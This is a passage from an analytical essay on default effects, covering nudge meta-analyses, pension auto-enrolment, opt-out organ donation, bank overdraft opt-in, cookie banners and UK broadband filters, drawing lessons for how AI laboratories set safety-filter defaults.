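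Another objection is that the average effect means very little, corrected or not. Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) reported in *Meaningless Means #1* that the largest effect on food choices in the data (d = 3.08) came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta, after which people ate more pasta. The smallest came from a restaurant menu that put the vegetarian dishes in their own section. Nobody can predict what a new menu will do from the average of the two. They also doubted the finding that financial nudges have no effect, since the category includes a default for car insurance. Researchers may have stopped testing defaults because the answer seems obvious, which would leave some large effects out of the literature.

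The corrections also rest on an assumption that the data can't confirm. In the published results, 91% of effects are positive. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), the models behind the near-zero averages assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, so they infer many unpublished negative results. The data would look the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. Using only the positive results and correcting for selection, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. An average of positive results has to be above zero, however, so this estimate is much better evidence of how well nudges work when they do work than of how often they work.

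More data hasn't settled the argument. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a review of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies. The review again found a small average effect that became indistinguishable from zero after correction, and it found no reliable way to predict which nudges would work.

The evidence that defaults have a real effect doesn't depend on any of these averages. Blumenstock and colleagues registered their trial, assigned the default at random and found a difference about 13 times its standard error, far more than chance would plausibly produce. The dispute does undermine the use of 0.68 as a forecast. If studies of defaults suffer from the same publication bias as other nudge studies, that figure is too high. Even a correct average would be of little use for predicting the effect on a particular safety setting.

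### What would move people from a safety default

A shorter menu path makes a safety setting easier to change, but often not by much, because deciding which position to choose is harder than finding the setting. The Afghan consultation suggests showing people the consequences of each position, so a laboratory could give developers a list of last week's requests that each position would have blocked. It could also require developers to choose a position when they first set up a product. This would make the decision harder to postpone, but developers whom the default would have suited would have to make it too.

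Reminders might affect safety settings more than they affected choices at Roshan, where employees had already received training and regular messages. A developer may not have noticed that their filter went from "block some" to "off" with a new version of Gemini. A notice would help that developer, but not one who has read about the change and still can't tell which position is better.

Making the control easier to reach doesn't reduce the endorsement effect. A developer who believes that Google chose "off" because it suits most products will still leave it there. Google's advice to adjust the settings only when an application consistently needs it encourages that belief. A laboratory that doesn't intend its default as advice would have to say so and explain why it chose it. The sceptical shoppers' behaviour suggests that users may loosen a strict default simply because they suspect it protects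 the company from embarrassment.

People would still measure losses from the default even if the setting took fewer steps to change. A developer who starts at "block some" loses protection by turning the filter off, while one who starts at "off" loses answers by turning it on. Both could prefer to stay where they are, even if their products are identical. The control's wording could strengthen this effect, because "turn off protection" and "allow more answers" draw attention to different losses. When a laboratory changes its default, existing customers may keep measuring losses from the old setting while new customers measure them from the new one.

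Time also matters with an agent's permission prompts. A busy user may give each prompt only a second or two, which is close to the conditions in which White and colleagues found their largest effects. If "allow" is already selected, a hurried user may approve an action that they would have stopped after a few more seconds' thought.

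## Retirement savings and organ donation: how much of the effect lasts

Most experiments on defaults end when people make their choice or, as at Roshan, a few months later. Employers and governments usually care about later outcomes, such as how much money people retire with or how many patients get a transplant. Researchers can use pension and transplant records to check how much of a default's early effect lasts that long.

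### Automatic enrolment at one company

In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) plan, a retirement account that workers pay into from their salary. The company enrolled them at 3% of salary unless they declined. Before then, employees had to sign up. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired in the year before and the year after the change, when both groups had been in the job for 3 to 15 months. Among those who had to sign up, 37% were saving in the plan, compared with 86% of those enrolled automatically.

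The comparison slightly overstates the effect of automatic enrolment, because the earlier group had been able to join the plan for only three months by then. A year later, 49% of the earlier group were saving, still far below 86%.

Most automatically enrolled savers (76%) also kept the default contribution rate of 3%, which only about one in ten of the other savers had picked. Madrian and Shea estimated how many people the default had drawn away from another rate. Automatic enrolment had brought an extra 48.5% of employees into the plan, and another 4.4% would have chosen 3% anyway. Together, these two groups would put 52.9% of employees at 3%. The actual figure among new employees was 65.1%, so about 12% had probably given up a different rate, usually a higher one.

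As a result, the average contribution among savers fell from 7.4% of salary to 4.4%. Across all employees, including those who saved nothing, it rose by only about 40%, from about 2.7% to 3.8%, even though participation had more than doubled.

A higher default can avoid some of this loss. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes an employer that raised its automatic rate from 3% to 6%. Participation stayed about the same, and the share contributing 6% after 15 to 24 months rose from 24% to 49%.

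### The same savings several years later

Some of the economists who had shown that automatic enrolment has a strong effect later tested how long that effect lasts. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic policies only for new employees. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before, and followed them for up to five years. The two groups were a reasonable match because they joined the same firms at nearly the same time, though the researchers had to adjust for some differences in age and pay.

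For each employee, Choi and colleagues estimated how much stayed in retirement savings after the job ended, assuming a 5% annual return. They then calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same sum. Suppose someone earning $40,000 is automatically enrolled at 3% and leaves after eight months with $800. At the time, an employer could close any account under $1,000 without asking and send the former employee a cheque. If the money never goes back into a retirement account, the constant rate is 0%, although a count of participants at six months would have included this person.

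Beshears and colleagues show how the estimated gain shrinks at the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone. Each row of the table includes the corrections from the rows above it.

| What the estimate takes into account | Gain in saving, as a percentage of income |
|---|---|
| First year in the job, projected forward | 2.2 |
| First five years in the job | 1.8 |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.5 |
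| Withdrawals | 0.6 |

The gain falls to 1.8% because people who had to enrol themselves gradually did so and raised their contributions. For some people, the default brought forward saving that they would have started later. Employees were less passive than the early research suggested. At the firms with automatic enrolment, about half of those still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice.

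The other reductions come from people changing jobs. Many firms let employees keep the employer's contributions only after a few years' service, and between 43% and 90% of new employees, depending on the firm, had left within five years. When people left, they withdrew 42% of their balances as cash. Automatic policies increased these withdrawals by creating many small accounts, which people are more likely to cash out and which employers could close.

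Automatic escalation, which raises a worker's contribution by 1% of income each year unless they opt out, lost much of its effect even sooner. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly counted people who hadn't opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions actually rose in 21 plans and found that 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Most of those who accepted would probably have raised their contributions anyway, since contributions rose almost as fast among coworkers without automatic escalation.

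Adding escalation to automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.2% of income. NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, gives 0.3%. The 0.2% figure is the least certain of the estimates, because it comes from two firms and would be 0.7% without adjusting for differences between the groups. It also depends on how many people accept the contribution increases. At plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 63% do, which would raise the estimate to 0.9%. At firms that introduced enrolment and escalation together, saving rose by 0.8% of income.

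A gain of 0.6% of income from automatic enrolment is still worth having, because it is about a fifth of what the comparison group saved and automatic enrolment costs little. In *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, the economist Alicia Munnell concludes from the reassessment that these policies help and do little harm, but raise saving much less than the researchers had originally thought.

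The withdrawals are a failure if the default was meant to raise retirement wealth, but they could be a success if it was meant to make people better off. As Beshears and colleagues point out, someone who has just lost a job may need the money more now than at 70.

New borrowing can also offset pension savings. When Britain introduced automatic enrolment, the government randomly assigned starting dates to employers with fewer than 30 staff, so Beshears and colleagues could measure the effect of each extra month on workers' finances. Each month added £32 to £38 in pension contributions and £7 in unsecured debt, which offset about a fifth of the new saving. Average credit scores improved slightly and loan defaults fell, so the extra borrowing doesn't seem to have put many people in financial difficulty. The American estimate of 0.6% doesn't subtract any such debt.

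### Presumed consent and actual donors

The gap between accepting a default and the resulting outcome is much larger for organ donation than for retirement savings. The 2003 article that reported the online experiment on donor defaults also compared 11 European countries. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) reports that the consent rate in that comparison averaged 98% in the seven opt-out countries and about 15% in the four opt-in ones. But the 98% includes everyone who hadn't objected, even people who had never thought about donation.

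The difference in actual donation was far smaller. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, report that the same 2003 article found donation rates 16% higher under opt-out. They also describe a survey of 4,005 British adults in which preselecting a box led 53% more people to visit the donor register's website than leaving it unselected. Fewer than 1% of all participants completed the registration.

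Consent given in advance matters only if a person dies in a way that allows donation. Fewer than 1% of people in the UK do, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation there. Even then, a hospital has to recognise that donation is possible, and in many opt-out countries the family has to agree.

Countries also differ in their hospitals, wealth and religion, so comparing them is a poor way to isolate the law's effect. Dallacker and colleagues instead tracked donations within Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales as each switched from opt-in to opt-out. These were the only five of 39 opt-out countries with usable records from before and after a real change in practice. The odds of donation had been rising by about 2.7% a year, and the switch made no clear difference to the trend. The best estimate was a fall of 1.7%, with a plausible range from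 a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. This is good evidence against the large increase many governments had hoped for, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of switching to opt-out by taking the change in donor numbers in six countries that switched between 2000 and 2023 and subtracting the change over the same years in 18 countries that kept opt-in. The table shows the estimated effect on the yearly number of donors per million people.

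| Country | Year of switch | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 2005 | −0.7 | −3.8 |
| Argentina | 2005 | +5.2 | −4.9 |
| Wales | 2015 | +4.9 | −3.6 |
| England | 2020 | −3.3 | −7.4 |
| Netherlands | 2020 | +1.6 | −2.2 |
| Scotland | 2021 | −0.6 | −5.6 |
| Average | | +1.2 | −4.6 |

Deceased donors rose by 7% on average, which could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a 4% fall to a 19% rise, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial increase. Argentina and Wales saw clear increases in this analysis. Dallacker and colleagues included both countries and found no overall effect, but they compared each country with its own earlier trend instead of with countries that hadn't switched.

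### The case that opt-out works

Steffel and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in their 2019 review of the evidence on consent, donation and transplants. They listed 21 studies that found an increase under opt-out, one that found a decrease, and four that found no difference or had unclear results. In the studies that compared countries and adjusted for factors such as health spending and road deaths, deceased donation was typically 13% to 43% higher under opt-out.

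More recent evidence is consistent with this. In *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, Felder and Abbasi (2025) compared 26 countries over 21 years. After adjusting for health spending and religion, they found that opt-out countries carried out about nine more transplants from deceased donors per million people each year.

The 21 favourable studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Some are surveys about hypothetical choices, and several have no statistical controls. One reports that donations more than doubled at a single Austrian transplant centre after opt-out began in 1982, but it compares the next few years with an average going back to 1965, when transplant surgery was far less developed. The better studies mostly compare countries that have had the same law for decades. Ten of Felder and Abbasi's 16 opt-out countries have Catholic majorities, compared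 with two of the ten opt-in countries, and the researchers acknowledge that religion may have influenced the choice of law. Only the Netherlands changed its law during the study period, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of switching.

Studies of countries that switched to opt-out are more relevant to a government deciding whether to do the same, but there are few of them. They suggest a small average gain at best, with considerable variation between countries. Steffel and colleagues disagree less than the titles imply, since they also say that opt-out needs good hospital infrastructure and support for families. Spain, which has the highest donation rate in the world, introduced opt-out in 1979, but Dallacker and colleagues note that donations began to rise only ten years later. Researchers have credited the rise to changes such as a national network of transplant coordinators.

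### England and the family's decision

England switched to opt-out organ donation on 20 May 2020, with a plan already in place to measure the result. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Evaluation of the impact of opt out legislation on consent rates* defines the consent rate as the share of families approached about donation where staff obtained consent. From the existing upward trend, the evaluators expected the rate to reach 73% without the new law, and they assumed the law would raise it to 78%. They allowed two years for the change to take effect. In the next 1,161 conversations with families, the consent rate was 61%.

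The 17-point shortfall exaggerates the decline, because the 78% was a forecast and England had never got above 69%. Consent fell by seven points from its rate of 68% in the last full year before the law. After adjusting for factors such as ethnicity, religion and whether the patient had registered a decision, the evaluators found that the odds of consent after the law were 0.71 times the odds before it, equivalent to a fall from 68% to about 60%. Changes in the mix of patients therefore can't explain much of the decline.

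The pandemic might explain the fall in family consent. The law took effect during England's first lockdown, and NHS Blood and Transplant accepts that it may never be possible to separate the two effects. Consent was still 69% from April to August 2020, then fell to 65% in 2021/22 and 61% in 2022/23. It did not recover as the pandemic receded, and across the UK it was down to 57% in 2025/26 (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2026). That makes the pandemic a less convincing explanation for the whole decline, but other things may also have changed over those five years, so the fall can't simply be attributed to the law.

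Families are probably a large part of the reason that the law had so little benefit. The English records from 2015 to 2023 show how much depends on whether they know what the patient wanted:

- where there was no known decision in favour of donation, 49% of conversations ended in consent
- where the patient had joined the register or carried a donor card, 91% did
- where the patient had told family or friends or put it in a will, 94% did

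Under opt-out, the law treats silence as consent, but a family may not. Dallacker and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged a presumed wish to donate to be weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one. In the UK in 2024/25, the consent rate was 48% where the law only presumed consent and 87% where the person had expressed a decision. Even then, 173 families overruled a relative who had wanted to donate.

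A new default can also prompt people to refuse in advance. Steffel and colleagues report that many registered donors changed their status to non-donor when the Netherlands switched its default. In the UK, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) reports that opt-out registrations have risen. Under the old system, some of those people might never have registered an objection, and their families might have agreed to donation.

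An independent evaluation of the English law by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine concluded that the expected improvements "have not materialised". The expert panel in NHS Blood and Transplant's *International experts advise on action to support more families to say yes* credited the law with showing strong government support for donation, but thought that legislation alone wouldn't raise consent enough.

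Consent, too, is only an intermediate outcome. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) reports almost the same number of deceased donors in the UK in 2025/26 (1,429) as in 2021/22 (1,397), although family consent fell over the period. A rise in donors whose hearts had stopped made up for a fall in brain-dead donors. A government that tracked only consent would have expected far fewer donors.

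### Fewer living donors

People can also donate a kidney or part of their liver while alive. Opt-out laws don't apply to these donations, yet Güntürkün and colleagues found 29% fewer living donors after six countries switched, with an estimated decrease in each country. For deceased and living donors combined, the best estimate was 3.4 fewer donors per million people, although the uncertainty range includes an increase. The two kinds of donor aren't interchangeable, because a deceased donor can provide several organs but a kidney from a living donor tends to work better for the patient.

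COVID-19 also complicates this result. The three countries with statistically clear falls (England, the Netherlands and Scotland) all switched in 2020 or 2021. Güntürkün and colleagues still found a fall when they repeated the analysis without the years from 2020 onwards, but only Slovakia, Argentina and Wales then had any data from after their switch.

People may be less willing to donate under opt-out because they think it has solved the organ shortage. In one experiment, 1,721 Germans and Austrians imagined living in a country with a given default and share of registered donors. When 85% of people were registered, participants under opt-out were less willing to donate to friends, acquaintances or strangers than participants under opt-in, by roughly 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Willingness to donate to close family was unaffected. Across three of the studies, participants under opt-out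 were also more likely to think there were already enough organs.

That belief probably isn't the whole explanation. Güntürkün and colleagues report that altruistic donations made up only about 10% of living kidney donations in the UK in 2019–20, so even if all of them had stopped, the total wouldn't have fallen by 29%. In a further experiment, Swiss participants who read a realistic account of what opt-out achieves were less likely to think supply was sufficient, but not clearly more willing to donate.

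Felder and Abbasi suggest another route, in which a family has less reason to give a kidney, and doctors less reason to raise the subject, if the patient is likely to get one from a deceased donor. They tested this using changes in accidental and violent deaths, which affect the supply of organs from deceased donors but shouldn't otherwise affect living donation. Each extra kidney from a deceased donor reduced living donations by 0.36, so patients still gained overall. This route can't explain the results in England, Scotland or Slovakia, where the estimates for both kinds of donor were negative. Mistaken optimism could explain all three, and the pandemic could also explain those in England and Scotland.

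### From a kept setting to a safer outcome

An AI laboratory can easily measure the share of developers who keep a cautious default, just as it is easy to measure the participation rate in a pension plan or the 98% consent rate for organ donation. But harm depends on what people do afterward.

Suppose that, without a filter, a laboratory's customers would pass on 1,000 harmful answers a month. Products that keep the default filter account for 900 of them, and the filter blocks 450 of those. In 200 of the blocked cases, the user rewords the request or goes to another service and gets the same help, so the filter prevents only 250. Some developers also trust the filter enough to drop their own checks, which would have stopped 100 of the answers that the filter misses. The net reduction is 150, a third of the 450 blocks in the filter's records. These numbers are invented, but each loss has a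 counterpart in the pension or organ donation evidence.

The last of them, dropping other checks, is the easiest to overlook. A parent who knows that a teenager's account has protections on by default may supervise it less, much as people may see less need for living donors once the law presumes consent. The organ donation studies don't show that parents or developers behave this way, but a laboratory could ask them about their other checks before and after it changes a default.

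A developer who starts with the filter off may turn it on after the first complaint, so a comparison in the first month would overstate the lasting benefit of a stricter default. A new model version can also return developers to the default setting, just as a new job puts workers back on the new employer's default contribution rate. Gemini's change to a default of "off" reached existing developers in this way.

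When someone else makes the final decision, it helps them to know whether the setting was chosen deliberately. A moderator reviewing a blocked message has more reason to uphold the block if the developer chose "block most" for a children's product than if nobody looked at the setting. Families treat a registered decision to donate organs differently from presumed consent for much the same reason.

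Laboratories could measure these effects better than most governments can. Google introduced its 2024 default together with new versions of the model, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of the two changes, just as England's could not separate the effect of its donation law from that of the pandemic. A laboratory could keep the model the same and give developers randomly chosen dates for a new default, as Britain did with small employers' pensions. It would then need to track what users and developers did after a block, including any checks they added or dropped, until it was clear whether the early difference lasted.

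## Privacy, overdrafts and internet filters: when defaults fail to hold

Employers who introduced automatic enrolment wanted their staff to stay enrolled, and so did the firms that managed the money. A default is much easier to keep in place when nobody gains from undoing it. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, examined what happened when American regulators applied the pension approach to bank overdrafts, where companies had a great deal to gain from undoing the default.

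### Signing up for a $27 fee

An overdraft occurs when a customer spends more than the account holds and the bank covers the difference. Before 2010, most American banks did this at their own discretion for card purchases and cash withdrawals, and charged a fee each time. At banks that a federal regulator studied in 2006, the median card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. If the customer repays after a week, the annual interest rate is:

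(27 ÷ 20) × (365 ÷ 7) × 100 ≈ 7,039%

About 14% of customers overdrew five or more times a year, and they paid over 90% of the fees. They were disproportionately poor and from minority groups. Fees on card and cash machine overdrafts brought banks an estimated $20 billion in 2009.

From 2010, a bank could charge these fees only to customers who had signed up for overdraft coverage. For everyone else, the bank would normally decline the purchase and charge nothing. The regulators cited the research on automatic enrolment and expected most people to stay with the default. They also expected banks to look for ways around it, so they added safeguards:

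- Customers had to sign up by a deliberate act, such as ticking a box or telling a member of staff.
- Banks had to offer the same account terms to customers who didn't sign up.
- The official notice about the choice couldn't include unrelated small print.
- Banks had to send anyone who signed up a confirmation that they could change their mind.

The people whom the rule was meant to protect were the most likely to sign up. Willis collected these figures from one large bank, the federal consumer finance regulator and the regulator's data on small local banks:

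| Customers | Share who signed up |
|---|---|
| One large bank, November 2010: fewer than 4 overdrafts a year | 21% |
| Same bank: 4 to 9 overdrafts a year | 41% |
| Same bank: 10 or more overdrafts a year | 53% |
| Several large banks, end of 2010: all accounts | 15% |
| Some of those large banks, 2012: new accounts | over 50% |
| Community banks offering coverage: all accounts | 60% |

Banks got customers to sign up for overdraft coverage largely within the letter of the law. They sent existing customers stamped cards that only needed a tick and a trip to the postbox. They added a sign-up button to cash machines and stationed staff nearby to recommend the service. They also telephoned people who often overdrew, since those customers were worth the most to them. For new customers, a bank could design the form so that keeping the default took as many ticks as leaving it. The regulators allowed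 this, although it turned their default into an active choice.

Willis doubts that customers simply wanted the coverage, because over 75% of people who had overdrawn in the previous year told a 2012 survey that they would rather have a card purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. People may choose differently at a petrol station with an empty tank than they do in a survey. But 90% of those who had paid a fee said they had overdrawn by mistake, so most of them weren't deliberately borrowing.

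Willis concludes that the default failed dramatically for frequent overdrafters. That seems right if the aim was to match automatic enrolment, but the default still had some effect. At the end of 2010, 85% of accounts at the large banks were still in it, as were nearly half of the heaviest users at the bank in the table. By one estimate, total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%. However, that total includes fees on cheques and regular payments, which the rule didn't cover, and banks had raised the average fee to between $30 and $35. The number of overdrafts that customers paid for may therefore have fallen by more than revenue did.

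### Willis's four conditions

By comparing overdrafts with pensions, Willis arrived at four conditions under which a default that the law imposes is likely to slip:

- A company with a strong motive opposes the default.
- The company has access to the people in it.
- Those people find the decision confusing.
- They are unsure what they want.

Confusion and uncertainty usually make people more likely to keep a default, as they did for Roshan's employees. With overdrafts, confusion instead helped the banks persuade customers to leave it. Many banks offered at least four ways of handling an overdraft, each with its own fees, and gave the expensive one names such as "Courtesy Pay" and "Bounce Protection". Customers who can't compare the options themselves are likely to listen to the bank's explanation of them.

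Companies are just as good at keeping people in a default that suits the company. When American telephone companies sold a wire-maintenance plan as an optional extra, 44% of customers bought it, but over 80% did when the plan was part of the standard package and customers had to remove it. Willis also cites an experiment in which the default had little or no effect on people's choices once the effort, the delay and any reason to read the default as advice were removed. If so, whoever designs the screen around a default has much of the influence over choices that people attribute to the default.

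The conditions are easy to apply to a safety setting. Suppose a regulator requires chat products to start every user on a strict position and lets users loosen it. A developer that loses customers to over-refusal has a motive to oppose the default and is in contact with its users every day. It could comply with the rule and still put a button marked "Get fuller answers" under each refusal. The users whose requests the filter blocked most often would see the button most often.

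### Leaving without learning

In Willis's account, defaults fail because someone pushes people to opt out. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, argue that defaults can also fail without that pressure. They divide the switching cost into a mechanical cost, which is the effort of making the change (often a single click), and an information cost, which is the effort of finding out whether the change is a good idea.

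Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that when learning about the options takes a lot of effort, people may skip it and leave the default anyway, acting on what they already believe. They call this uninformed opt-out, and they call a default that people leave in this way slippery. Many other writers on defaults assume that the effort of learning keeps people at the default, just as the effort of opting out does.

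An invented example shows how this can happen even to someone who calculates carefully. A developer's filter is on by default. Turning it off has an even chance of gaining the developer $150 or losing $50, depending on what its users ask. The click costs $1 of staff time, and testing to find out which outcome applies costs $200. The developer's options are worth:

- keeping the filter on: $0
- turning it off without testing: (0.5 × 150) − (0.5 × 50) − 1 = $49
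- testing, then turning it off only if that pays: 0.5 × (150 − 1) − 200 = −$125.50

The developer turns the filter off untested, and half the time this is a mistake. If the change cost $60 instead of $1, turning the filter off untested would be worth −$10, so developers would keep the default, including those who would have been better off without it. If testing cost only $20, testing first would be worth $54.50 and the developer would do it. Making the change harder therefore keeps people in the default whether or not it suits them, while making the consequences easier to learn helps them choose the right setting. These figures exclude external harm, which the developer has no financial reason to count.

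The example assumes that the developer knows the odds, but overdraft customers often didn't. Most people, including those who frequently overdrew, expected not to overdraw again, and anyone who believes that will think the coverage costs nothing.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also apply their theory to pensions, the usual example of a sticky default. They report that about 60% of employees left the traditional default of saving nothing, and that a similar share left the 3% default, often without good information. This is closer to Choi and colleagues' research, in which many people eventually changed their rate, than to Madrian and Shea's earlier results. But leaving a default doesn't prove ignorance. An employee who moves from 3% to 6% to collect the employer's full contribution may know little about retirement planning and still know enough to make that choice.

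The Afghan experiment looks like a counterexample, because switching was easy and information was hard to get, yet people kept the default. The difference may be that most of Roshan's employees had no firm idea of the right savings rate, so they had no belief to act on. Someone already convinced that filters are a nuisance, or that overdraft cover is a harmless precaution, doesn't need to learn anything before changing the setting. A strict safety default is probably more vulnerable to this than a pension default, because refusals are annoying and visible, while the developer never sees the harmful answers that the filter prevented.

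### Cookie banners, tracking prompts and training data

European privacy law makes refusal the default for most advertising cookies, the small files that let companies follow people between websites, unless the visitor actively agrees to them. All four of Willis's conditions apply: the site earns money from tracking, it can ask every visitor, the explanations are long, and few people have settled views about advertising technology companies they have never heard of.

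The share of people who consent to tracking depends heavily on the banner's design. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, showed 40 people different banners as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing detailed options on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Forty people is a small sample, but Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website and also found that design had large effects. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to tracking by outside companies if sites asked about each purpose separately and ticked nothing in advance. The legal default is the same in all these designs, so it is of very little use for predicting how many people end up tracked.

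Apple's tracking prompt works under different conditions. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites, using a box with two equally simple answers. Before then, apps could track people who hadn't found the setting that prevented it. Estimates of the share who allow tracking range from about a quarter to about half, largely because analysts count different users and apps. App makers have the same motive as websites to get consent, but Apple controls the buttons and doesn't let apps withhold features from people who refuse. This supports Willis's emphasis on access. It also fits Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's account, because people can refuse with one click and need no more information to refuse than to accept.

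With chat assistants, the company that wants the data usually also sets the default, so it doesn't need to get users to change it. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its free and individual paid plans whether it could train models on their chats. The pop-up for existing users had a prominent "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch already set to "on". Agreeing also let Anthropic keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. Business accounts were exempt. At the time, OpenAI similarly had training on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts and off for business ones. This may be because businesses have lawyers to read the terms and can take large contracts elsewhere.

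No opt-out rates seem to be public for either company. Older privacy settings suggest how a company could keep the rate low. Willis describes Facebook's 50 privacy buttons and 170 options, with the company's own choices labelled "recommended". Willis also describes a version of Internet Explorer that made people opt out of tracking by advertisers each time they opened the browser.

### Britain's home internet filters

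Britain's filters for home broadband are the closest older parallel to an AI safety setting. They block categories of content such as pornography, violence and self-harm. The account holder can adjust them, and that choice affects everyone in the home. In 2013 the government agreed with the four largest providers (BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media) that new customers would have to make a choice about filtering when they set up their connection. David Cameron, then prime minister, said in a speech that "if you just click next or enter, then the filters are automatically on" (quoted by a peer in a later debate, Parallel Parliament, 2016).

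Ofcom, the communications regulator, found very low take-up at three of the four providers, even though this is in theory a strong default. People could accept it simply by moving on, and many were in a hurry to get online. The table combines figures from ISPreview's *UK ISP Adult Internet Website Blocking Report Finds Limited Take-up* (2014) and *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015).

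| Provider | New customers with filters, 2014 | New and existing customers with filters, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| BT | 5% | 6% |
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Virgin Media | 4.3% | 12.4% |

Virgin's 2014 figure is the least informative because only about 35% of its new customers saw the choice. According to IT Pro's *Just one in seven households use porn filters*, Virgin believed that the engineer who installed the connection often clicked past the question. The engineer, who had no reason to care about the answer, was like a developer who picks a setting for users who never see it.

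TalkTalk had offered filters since 2011, and 20% of its customers used them before it pre-ticked the box. Take-up then rose to 36%. *Ofcom report shows consumers don't want filters*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, which opposed the policy, suggests that the increase came from people who simply clicked "continue". This is plausible, and would mean that the pre-ticked box almost doubled take-up. But TalkTalk's filters had also received a lot of publicity, and some of the 36% may have chosen only virus protection.

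More than nine in ten new customers at BT and Sky declined internet filters, even though the box to turn them on was supposedly pre-ticked. By comparison, only 18% of people in the 2003 organ donation experiment left the opt-out default, which also took one click to change. One explanation is that the filter default was sometimes weak or absent. SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* (2014) describes the option as pre-ticked at all four providers. However, Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Debate* (2016) records Baroness Benjamin telling the House of Lords two years later that BT used "active choice". Sky later described its rivals' method as just asking customers to choose. Requiring customers to answer a question also draws their attention to the choice, which tends to weaken a default.

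Many customers may also have had a clear preference. Homes without children have little use for a filter that blocks adult sites, and Ofcom didn't report which of the new customers had children. Even among parents of 5- to 15-year-olds, only 26% used their provider's filter in 2015. About half of the parents who didn't use it said they preferred to talk to their children or supervise them in other ways, and four in ten said they trusted their child to be sensible. Parents can have either reason without knowing much about the filter.

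Uninformed opt-out probably also played a part. Only 57% of those parents knew that such filters existed, although by then the providers had asked nearly every customer about them. Some parents had presumably answered and forgotten, which suggests they hadn't looked closely at the options.

### How Sky got from 8% to 62%

The providers had also promised to ask their existing customers. Sky first emailed them, and fewer than 5% responded. In January 2015 it emailed everyone who had joined before the filters existed and hadn't yet made a choice, this time saying it would turn the filter on if they didn't answer. The first time someone in the home tried to open a blocked site, a page appeared that let the account holder change the setting or switch it off.

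Sky (2015) reported in July that around 70% of these customers had kept the filter. In December Sky (2015) gave a more precise figure of 62% using parental controls, compared with 5% to 10% for other providers' customers. Ofcom's breakdown accounts for the gap between 70% and 62%:

- 61% had the setting for age 13, which was Sky's default
- 1% had the stricter PG setting
- 8% had the setting for age 18, which protects against malicious software but leaves adult sites open
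- the remaining 30% had switched the filter off

Yet Ofcom also put Sky's take-up at only 30% to 40%, in figures from the same month, June 2015. Both sets of figures can be right because Sky's percentages cover customers who joined before the filters and hadn't made a choice, whereas Ofcom's range covers both new and existing customers. For example, if 70% of the customers in Sky's roll-out had some kind of filter and 8% of all its other customers did (the rate for new customers in 2014), overall take-up would be 30% with about 35% of Sky's customers in the roll-out, and 40% with about 52%.

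Sky said only that it had contacted "millions", so nobody outside the company can check those shares exactly. Alphr's *Porn blocking* (2015) put the roll-out at five million customers, but that is inconsistent with Ofcom's range of 30% to 40%. If 70% of five million homes had filters, Sky would have needed roughly 9 to 12 million broadband customers for the overall rate to fall in that range, and it had far fewer.

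Public discussion soon left out the narrower group. The *Daily Mail* reported that seven in ten Sky broadband customers had turned the filters on, and ISPreview's *Do 7 out of 10 Sky Broadband Users Really Censor Adult Sites?* (2015) corrected the claim the same day. In the Lords debate, Baroness Benjamin cited the 61% as a share of Sky's "existing customers" and used it to argue for a law. An AI laboratory could cause the same confusion by announcing that 62% of developers kept a strict default if it had counted only developers who had never opened the settings menu.

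### What the 62% wanted

Sky saw the result as evidence that customers were engaged. It argued that they had wanted filters all along but had ignored emails and pop-ups, or were too busy setting up their connection to think about filters. Choose was more sceptical in *Parental controls for all following Sky decision?*, pointing out that hardly anyone had made the filter stricter and the great majority had left it as Sky set it. Many of them may never have looked at it.

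Both have a point. At least 39% of the customers in the roll-out ended up with a setting other than the default, mostly "off", so the new approach got more people to decide than the earlier email had. For the 61% at the default, it's impossible to tell from the figures which parents were pleased with it and which never noticed it. A household that never tried to open a blocked site would never have seen the page offering a choice. Sky was proud of having received only 27 calls for help with the process, but customers who didn't know the filter was on had no reason to call.

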